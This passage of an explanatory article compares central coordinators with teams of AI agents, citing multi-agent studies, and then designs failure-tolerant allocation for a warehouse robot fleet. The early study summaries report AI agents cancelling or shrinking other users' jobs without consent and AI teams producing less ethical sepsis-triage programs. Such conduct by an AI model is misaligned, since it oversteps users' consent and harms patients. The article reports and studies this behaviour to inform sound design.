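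Those workers are also a poor example of decentralised allocation, because a program joined their answers without checking them. The peers that debated are a fairer comparison. They completed slightly more tasks than the teams with an orchestrator, but which did better depended on the task. For financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than one agent, and debating peers scored 75% higher. In the planning game, where each step depended on the last, the orchestrator's team scored 50% lower than one agent, and the peers scored 42% lower.

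The teams that combined an orchestrator with messages between workers had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for a pure orchestrator and 3.2% for peers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement's complexity. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, most teams had four agents or fewer, and the tasks didn't centre on competition for a shared resource.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied that kind of competition in *Worse Together*. They gave several users' requests either to one coordinator or to a team in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes awaiting release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.

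| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. Teams failed in different ways across the settings. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 never did. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents with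 only shared notes and the calendar did better than those that could also send messages.

The fixes suggest that a coordinator helps partly because of its information and priorities, not only because it has the power to decide. For the computing budget, the best fix was a team lead told to rank the jobs by value. But in the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all had the release manager's order of priority. Someone still had to set that order, but agents that already had it wouldn't need to contact anyone during an outage. At the clinic, the fix was to give every agent instructions that included a rule to book urgent patients for the same day. For group orders, letting only a lead check out hardly helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46% for running them again.

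These comparisons gave each side some advantages. The coordinator received every user's request in one place, so its lead reflects better information as well as central control. The improved clinic teams had instructions that the coordinator they beat lacked. Each fix was also specific to its setting.

A smaller experiment shows what agents lose when they can't observe one another's choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to choose between service A, with room for six jobs, and service B, with room for two. When they all received evidence that A was working again, they could all choose A, which completed six jobs and left B idle. An allocator could have sent six agents to A and two to B, so that they completed eight jobs. Without an allocator, the agents could still have achieved much of that gain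 by each choosing A with a probability of 81%, which would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

An orchestrator that divides up the work may not take responsibility for the result. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

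In the main test by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of agents made up of a project manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

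The researchers say the main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, so the team was less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Differences in those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. In a second test, on a news recommender, the gaps were mostly smaller and the explanation fitted less well.

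Telling programmers to report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. The original team already had a central manager, so the experiment shows that having a centre is not enough if nobody checks the combined result, but it doesn't show whether a team needs one. The tests also used only Claude models.

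### What average results leave out

Like the shared scheduler described earlier, an orchestrator can concentrate errors even as it lowers their average number, so a lower average doesn't show that the worst case is smaller. Suppose an orchestrator makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, and each mistake affects all 100 of its agents. In a team without an orchestrator, each of 100 agents independently makes a mistake in 2% of rounds. The orchestrator's team has half as many agents in error on average, but all 100 are in error about once every 100 rounds. The other team has more than ten agents in error less than once in 100,000 rounds.

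Experiments of this size can't reliably detect rare disasters. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their best fix also worked well at the 10th percentile, but with 30 runs that is roughly the third-worst result. A team that fails disastrously once in 1,000 runs on average has a 97% chance of completing 30 runs without such a failure.

Agents without a centre may not fail independently either. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how one agent's false belief spreads through a team. In the model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error if several others repeat it. If each has a 20% chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 59%. A mistake can therefore spread widely in a group where everyone talks to everyone, even without an orchestrator.

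Supporters of central allocation can argue that systems without an allocator often still depend on something central that is harder to see. For example, the unmanaged junction has a shared list of safe paths, and the drone suppliers have a shared record. An explicit allocator at least gives engineers one place to monitor and repair, and it can prevent the everyday conflicts that caused so much trouble for Paliskara and colleagues' teams.

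The best reply is that agents can share rules and priorities without a live answer from the same service before every action. The software team already had the release order, so it could, in principle, have kept working if the release manager had become unreachable. A faulty rule can still mislead everyone, but engineers can test it in advance, and it doesn't go offline. If a simultaneous failure would be irreversible, an operator might reasonably accept worse everyday results to make one less likely.

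The experiments don't settle this argument because they compare coordinators and teams only when both are working. A more direct test would disable or corrupt the coordinator partway through Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, then compare the damage with what the teams lose under normal conditions.

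## How can an allocator be designed so that its failure is survivable?

Suppose a warehouse has 500 robots that carry goods to packers. They share 100 chargers and 250 aisles, and each aisle is wide enough for only one robot. A single allocator decides which robot may use each charger and aisle. At a busy moment, 200 robots are in aisles, 80 are charging and 220 are in the main corridors. An allocator failure is survivable if nobody is hurt and the robots can resume work before the delay does lasting damage.

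The warehouse is invented, but its robots follow a real standard, VDA 5050. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), from Germany's automotive industry association (VDA), defines the messages that such robots and their allocator exchange. It does not cover traffic rules, cybersecurity or safety requirements, so the designer has to supply them.

### Finding what depends on the allocator

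The designer starts by listing every action that needs a grant, what the robot does without one, and how long that stays safe. The times below are assumptions that an operator would replace with measurements.

| Action | What the robot does without a grant | How long that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an aisle | Waits at the entrance | 3 minutes, until the queue blocks a corridor |
| Drive on inside an aisle | Stops at the end of its granted route | No time at all if people need the aisle as an escape route |
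| Start charging | Parks with the charge it has left | 30 minutes on a nearly empty battery |
| Leave a charger | Stays plugged in | Hours, though no other robot can use the charger |
| Go through a fire door | Stops in front of it | Hours, but no time at all in the doorway |

Under VDA 5050, the allocator also communicates with doors, gates and lifts, so if it fails, a robot with a clear route may still reach a closed door.

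The case in the second row requires a change to the design. VDA divides each order into a "base", which the robot may drive, and a "horizon", which the allocator has planned but not yet released. A robot that loses contact drives to the end of its base and stops there, even if that is halfway down an aisle. The allocator should therefore release the whole aisle visit at once, including the route out to a place where the robot can wait. This makes the allocator less flexible, because it can't change a base after sending it.

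The allocator has dependencies of its own. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) warn in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that a service is only as available as the things it depends on. Suppose the robots can get grants only when the wireless network, the message server, the allocator, its database and the login service all work. If each has 99.99% availability and they fail independently, grants stop for about 4.4 hours a year, five times as long as if only the allocator could fail.

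Hazard analysis then shows which entries in the list matter most. Reid and colleagues separate three questions: what could happen, what can be measured about its likelihood and impact, and whether the risk is acceptable. Their guide covers only the first two. They wrote it for teams of language models, but the method also suits robots.

To estimate the delay caused when robots lose contact inside an aisle, the operator could count the gaps in a month of radio logs and simulate how many other robots each gap delays. If 12 gaps a month each hold up four robots for three minutes, the loss is 144 robot-minutes. The 4.4 hours of full outage add up to about 11,000 lost robot-minutes a month, or 76 times as much, so more of the budget should go to full outages. The ranking could change if one of the 12 robots stopped in an escape route, since robot-minutes don't measure danger to people.

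The list should also include the information behind each grant. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 and a purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number without question. Similarly, a robot in the warehouse could wrongly report that it had left an aisle, and the allocator would then send the next robot in.

### How long should a lease last?

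Each robot holds its aisle on a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. If a robot loses contact with the allocator just before a renewal, it can still keep working for 40 seconds, which is the minimum. But if a robot breaks down just after renewing, the allocator has to keep the aisle closed for the full 60 seconds, because it can't distinguish a broken robot from one that has only lost radio contact.

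With a lease of *L* seconds renewed every *R* seconds, a robot can keep working through an allocator outage of at least *L* − *R* seconds, and a robot that fails holds its aisle for up to *L* seconds. If each of the 500 robots holds one lease, the allocator receives 500/*R* renewals a second.

| Lease | Renewal every | Silence a robot can always ride out | Longest hold by a dead robot | Renewals per second |
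|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 100 |
| 60 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 25 |
| 60 s | 5 s | 55 s | 60 s | 100 |
| 300 s | 100 s | 200 s | 300 s | 5 |

Frequent renewal also protects against lost messages. With a renewal every 20 seconds, a robot has only two chances to renew before its lease runs out. If one renewal in 100 goes missing at random, some robot in the fleet will needlessly lose its lease about every seven minutes. Retrying a few seconds after each failure nearly eliminates these losses and adds little traffic.

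A lease should at least outlast the interruptions from which the allocator normally recovers without help. Google's Chubby, a service that grants locks to other programs, usually runs as five replicas, one of which coordinates the rest. When the coordinator fails, the others normally elect a new one within a few seconds, but *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports delays of up to 30 seconds. A 60-second lease would cover a delay that long, unlike a 15-second one.

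Leases on chargers can be longer. Burrows designed Chubby for locks that programs hold for hours or days, rather than seconds, because a brief outage then delays few clients. A robot that charges for an hour could hold a ten-minute lease. If it failed, nearby robots would be little affected, since 20 chargers are free.

Lengthening a lease soon stops saving much work. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for computers that keep copies of shared files. In its measurements, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases. The server's total load was then within 5% of what it would have been if leases never expired. Those figures come from one small system in the 1980s, but they suggest starting with a short lease and lengthening it only for a specific reason.

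The robot has to treat its lease as slightly shorter than it is, to allow for slow messages and inaccurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock on the robot or a fast clock on the allocator is dangerous, while the opposite errors only waste time.

An expired lease frees a file for the next program, but it doesn't remove a broken-down robot from an aisle. The warehouse therefore needs sensors at the ends of each aisle to confirm that it is empty. Until the sensors confirm this, the allocator should send other robots elsewhere and call a person. The allocator should be equally careful when it withdraws a grant early. VDA requires it to treat the grant as still in force until the robot confirms the withdrawal.

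An allocator that loses its records in a restart must still respect the leases it granted before the restart. According to Gray and Cheriton, the simplest method is to wait for the longest possible lease to run out before granting anything. That means waiting one minute for aisles and ten for chargers. They consider a saved record worthwhile only if leases last much longer than the restart, so the warehouse could save its charger leases and wait out the others.

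### What a robot does as its lease runs out

The fallback has four stages: finish the granted move, clear the aisle, continue slowly under local rules, and stop. For a robot that needs up to 20 seconds to leave its aisle, the timing could be as follows.

| Time since the last successful renewal | Robot's action |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Gets no answer, keeps asking at random intervals and finishes its granted move |
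| 35 seconds | Heads for the exit |
| 55 seconds | Is out of the aisle, with five seconds to spare for clock errors and delays |
| 55 seconds to 5 minutes | Drives slowly to a parking bay under local rules |
| 5 minutes, or sooner if the rules don't cover the situation | Stops and waits for a person |

A robot lifting a shelf can't leave at once, so it shouldn't start a lift it can't finish by the 35-second mark. If contact returns after the robot has left, the robot needs a new grant before it goes back in.

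The local rules could cause collisions in a partial outage, when some robots follow them and others still act on grants. The safest remedy is to use the same rules in the corridors whether or not the allocator is working. The allocator never gives a robot exclusive use of a corridor, and every robot there keeps to the one-way system, follows at a safe distance and gives way to whatever its sensors detect. A robot that loses contact then drives as it did before, only more slowly. This makes everyday traffic somewhat slower, because an allocator that controlled the corridors could pack robots more tightly.

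The robots can follow these rules offline, because VDA lets the allocator send them maps of one-way areas and speed limits in advance. But the standard forbids a robot to drive any part of its route that the allocator hasn't released, so the manufacturer would have to add the drive to the parking bay as a separate mode.

The four stages work well for one robot, but there may not be room for 500 to follow them at once. Suppose the corridors have 1,200 metres of lane and a stopped robot takes up two metres, including the gap behind it. If all 200 robots in the aisles join the 220 already in the corridors, they will fill 840 metres, or 70% of the lanes, and many would never reach a bay.

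VDA lets the operator set, for each zone, how a robot reacts if it loses its grant while inside. If 150 of the 200 robots are in dead-end aisles that nobody needs as an escape route, those 150 can stop where they are. The corridors then hold 270 robots, which fill 45% of the lanes. Stopping inside is safe only because the sensors keep the allocator from sending in another robot after the lease expires.

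A person could also drive a stranded robot by remote control. In *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, Wagner, Toenning and colleagues call this a practical fallback for rare cases and propose adding it to the standard, which doesn't natively support it. It suits a single robot blocked by a fallen box but would be slow for a large fleet. At two minutes per robot, five operators would need almost three hours to move 420 robots.

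### Working from stored decisions

Parking every robot is safe but stops all work. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a less drastic approach, static stability, in which a system keeps doing what it was doing before a dependency failed, although it gets no updates. In Amazon's EC2, for example, each physical machine holds all the information it needs to route traffic for the virtual servers it hosts, so those servers can still communicate if the software that starts new ones fails.

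In the warehouse, the allocator could apply this by giving each robot its next five jobs in advance, along with the order in which robots use each aisle. Unlike a timetable, an order such as "robot 12 enters aisle 7 after robot 9 leaves" still works when a robot is late, as long as the aisle's sensors can signal directly to robot 12 that robot 9 has gone. If each job takes two minutes, the robots have ten minutes of work without the allocator.

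These stored jobs are in effect ten-minute leases, and like any long lease, they can keep others waiting when the holder fails. If robot 9 breaks down, robot 12 and every robot behind it have to wait, and the allocator can't safely change the order for a robot it can't reach. The warehouse might therefore store jobs only for its 50 busiest aisles and use 60-second leases elsewhere.

Stored decisions also go out of date, as the flight data did when NATS's system failed in 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel adds that flight plans change more often during a disruption because airlines look for other routes and departure times. A warehouse's stored jobs could also go out of date faster during a disruption, when the robots most need them, if customers cancelled late orders and managers moved urgent ones forward.

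### A check that can refuse a grant

Leases and fallbacks protect against an allocator that stops responding, but not against one that sends two robots into the same aisle, because each robot still receives a valid lease on time. The warehouse also needs an independent safety device that can block a dangerous move even when the allocator has permitted it. Traffic signals have a similar device, called a conflict monitor.

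The check here has two parts. A barrier at each aisle entrance stays closed while the aisle's sensors detect a robot inside. Each robot also has a laser scanner, wired directly to its brakes, that stops it if anything is too close ahead. Neither part takes instructions from the allocator or shares its network, and both stop the robot if they lose power or a sensor fails.

Robots that follow VDA 5050 already reject some orders, including those that are malformed, out of date or impossible to carry out. These checks are useful but provide only limited protection, because an order to enter an occupied aisle can be correctly written and easy to carry out.

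The scanner can prevent a collision only if the robots detect each other far enough apart to stop. Two robots that meet head-on at 1.5 metres per second, each taking 0.2 seconds to react and then braking at 1 m/s², need about 2.9 metres between them to stop. At a blind corner where they first detect each other at two metres, they would collide even though both scanners worked. A speed limit of 1.2 metres per second would prevent this. The limit has to be stored on the robot, since a faulty allocator might leave it out of the grant.

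The warehouse also has to space its robots farther apart than Dresner and Stone's manager spaced cars, or the scanners will keep stopping robots that are in no danger.

The check can't detect a grant that is safe but wasteful. An allocator could send every robot to the furthest charger, or never give one packer any goods, without triggering a scanner. Someone has to monitor output as well, for example by setting an alarm for any order that has waited ten times longer than usual. The check can also leave two robots stopped face to face in an aisle, each waiting for the other to move, until a person separates them.

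### Smaller failures through cells

Designers could divide the warehouse into five cells, each with 100 robots and its own allocator, so that one failed allocator stops only a fifth of the fleet. How much this helps depends on how often robots cross between cells. One failed cell disrupts 20% of trips if trips stay inside one cell, but about 60% if a typical trip passes through three of the five.

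AWS makes a similar calculation for its data centres, which it groups into isolated zones. Suppose one of three zones is faulty and a request passes through two services, each of which picks a zone at random. The request has a four in nine chance of avoiding the faulty zone. If the second service always uses the same zone as the first, the chance rises to two in three. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) calls this arrangement a "silo" pattern and reports that many of Amazon's customers use it in their own systems.

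The remaining cells need spare capacity to take over the stopped cell's work. With three zones, AWS provides 50% more capacity than it normally needs, so that any two can carry the full load. With five cells, 25% more is enough. But spare robots can't fetch goods stored only in the stopped cell, so the warehouse also has to keep its most popular goods in at least two cells.

The aisles still have to be divided into cells, which a central program could do once a day. If that program failed, the cells would keep the previous day's boundaries and the robots would continue working with little disruption. Burrows suggests a similar arrangement for short-lived locks, in which Chubby assigns groups of locks to smaller lock servers that then handle individual requests.

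Cells don't protect against faults that reach all of them at once. AWS updates the software in different zones on different days, so that a bad update affects only one zone before engineers withdraw it. The warehouse should also stagger changes to maps and settings, because data can cause a crash too, as a policy did in Google's Service Control in 2025. Five allocators on the same wireless network would still all fail if the network failed.

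### A backup that isn't a copy

A backup that does much less than the main allocator takes little work to write separately, and writing it separately reduces the risk of a common-cause failure. The warehouse's backup divides the 250 aisles into 25 blocks of ten and admits one robot to each block, in order of arrival. It doesn't plan routes, and it gives priority only to orders on an urgent list. With 25 robots in the aisles instead of 200, the warehouse does about an eighth of its normal work.

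To take over safely, the backup follows these steps:

1. It waits 60 seconds, so that every aisle lease from the main allocator runs out.
2. Meanwhile it collects the robots' positions. VDA requires each robot to report at least every 30 seconds, so every robot in contact will have reported by the end of the wait.
3. It compares the reports with the aisle sensors and closes any block where they disagree.
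4. It starts granting, with fencing tokens higher than any the main allocator used.

A backup allocator should not begin by processing the request that stopped the main one, as NATS's backup did. It should also need little help to start. AWS's *Static stability* advises that the most reliable recovery is the one requiring the fewest changes. If the backup first had to rent a server, download a map and obtain a password, a failure at any of those steps could prevent it from starting, possibly because of the same fault that stopped the main allocator.

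The backup can still make the same mistakes as the allocator it replaces. For example, if both use a map that omits a new wall, both will send robots towards the wall. The UK review panel recommended that NATS explain which of its systems use different software and which do not, and look for weaknesses the systems share through the data they handle.

A backup can also be weak because staff aren't trained to use it. NATS had terminals at a second control centre in Prestwick, but they were little help because the staff there hadn't been trained to enter full flight plans.

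### Limiting what a stolen key can do

VDA leaves security to the operator's message server. The operator should at least have each allocator sign its grants, and give each cell's allocator a key that is valid only for that cell. If the robots check what each key covers, someone who stole one key could misdirect at most 100 robots. Microsoft's email service failed to make this kind of check in 2023.

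Key lifetimes involve the same trade-off as lease lifetimes. If a key lasts an hour and the allocator renews it every 15 minutes, the allocator can keep working for at least 45 minutes without the service that issues keys, but a stolen copy works for up to an hour. A key that lasts five minutes limits a thief to those five minutes, but even a short fault in the issuing service would stop every robot.

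Narrow keys don't protect against an attacker who controls the allocator, because the allocator will keep receiving new keys. They also don't help if someone feeds the allocator false positions. In both cases, the barriers and scanners would still prevent most collisions, but an attacker could stop work.

### Outages on purpose

A fallback that nobody has used may not work, and people get few chances to test it when the allocator rarely fails. Chubby began as a way for programs to choose a leader. Virji and Suriar describe how it quickly came to be used also for distributing settings and helping programs find one another. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams at Google built services that couldn't work without it, and users noticed when it did fail.

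Google responded by making Chubby less reliable on purpose. It sets a target for the service's availability. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If real failures haven't brought availability down to the target in a quarter, engineers briefly switch Chubby off. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that people rely on the performance they actually get rather than the official target. Planned outages reveal an unwise dependence soon after a team creates it, while it is still easy to remove.

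Four deliberate ten-minute outages a year at peak load would lose the warehouse up to 20,000 robot-minutes. The real outages in the earlier estimate lose about 131,000, so the deliberate ones would save more time than they lose if they led to changes that cut the real losses by more than about 15%. Running three of the four at night with 100 robots would reduce the planned loss to 8,000 robot-minutes. Night tests would miss the problem of crowded corridors, though, so at least one has to take place at peak load.

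Google's method tests only what happens when the allocator goes silent. For the other failures, Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They also advise increasing the possible harm in stages. The warehouse could begin with a simulation, then move to 20 robots in an empty area at night, then one cell, then the whole building.

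A simulation in which every message arrives would be poor evidence of how leases handle lost messages. The operator can improve the simulation by replaying the gaps recorded in real radio logs.

### Finding the fault quickly

Outages also last longer when engineers can't work out what is wrong. NATS needed four hours to find the cause of its failure in 2023, and several of the obstacles the Civil Aviation Authority's panel identified had little to do with the faulty program:

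- NATS's engineers knew both of the affected systems well, but only the manufacturer fully understood how they interacted. Nobody had clearly documented the connections between systems.
- The most specialised engineer didn't recognise the message in the fault log.
- The system's design made it hard to verify the on-call engineer's password.

Besides better contingency plans, the panel recommended that NATS review its software checks and have skilled engineers on site at busy times. NATS had based its rosters on planned maintenance, so these engineers were at home on public holidays, when no maintenance was planned but traffic was heavy. NATS calculated that having them on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might not be worth the money all year, but thought it was in the busy summer months.

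The warehouse can apply most of this cheaply. It needs an up-to-date diagram of what connects to what, a log that records which request the allocator was processing when it stopped, and a login that works when the network is down. One named person on each shift should be authorized to call the manufacturer straight away. The specialist should be on site in the weeks before Christmas, even if no maintenance is due.

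### Acceptance tests for the warehouse

Before the allocator goes into service, the operator should derive unambiguous pass marks from the figures chosen above.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Full outage at peak load | Switch off the main allocator and its backup for 30 minutes while all 500 robots are in use | No collisions. Every escape route is clear within 60 seconds and every robot has stopped in a permitted place within 5 minutes |
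| Restart with every robot waiting | Restart the allocator without its records while all 500 robots ask for grants | No aisle grants for 60 seconds, an answer for every robot within 2 minutes, and no aisle granted twice |
| Conflicting grant | Order a second robot into an occupied aisle, 300 times | The second robot never enters, and an alarm identifies both grants within 5 seconds |
| Partial outage | Cut off half the robots by radio | No connected robot enters an aisle that a disconnected one still occupies |
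| Dead robot | Switch off a robot inside an aisle | The aisle stays closed until the sensors show it is empty, and a person gets an alert within 90 seconds |
| Harmful request | Send a request that is known to crash the main allocator | The backup sets the request aside and starts granting within 2 minutes |
| Wrong key | Sign a grant for one cell with another cell's key | Every robot refuses it |
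| Diagnosis | Introduce a fault without warning during a holiday shift | The staff on duty identify the faulty part within 15 minutes |

The two-minute limit for a restart allows 60 seconds for old leases to run out. If the allocator can answer 50 requests a second and new ones arrive at 25 a second, it needs another 20 seconds to clear the 500 already waiting, which leaves 40 seconds to spare. The test will fail if the robots retry too often, so it also checks their random retry delays and the allocator's queue limit.

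The conflicting grant needs 300 trials without a failure to give reasonable confidence that the check fails less than 1% of the time. If it failed 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, which is realistic only in simulation or on an automatic test rig. Testers should also disable the barrier for some trials, at low speed and with nobody nearby, because otherwise it would stop every robot before the scanner had to act.

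A 30-minute outage doesn't test what happens when batteries run flat, so the operator should run a longer one in a single cell. The full outage also needs a baseline, which the operator could get by repeating it, first in simulation, with a simple rule that every robot stops where it is. The operator could then compare the blocked escape routes and the time to return to normal output. If the four-stage fallback does no better, the simpler rule is preferable because it has fewer parts that can fail.

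Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update, because a new version can change how the whole group behaves. In the warehouse, a new map or a new model of robot should also trigger a retest. A heavier robot might need 30 seconds instead of 20 to leave an aisle, and would still be inside when its lease ran out.
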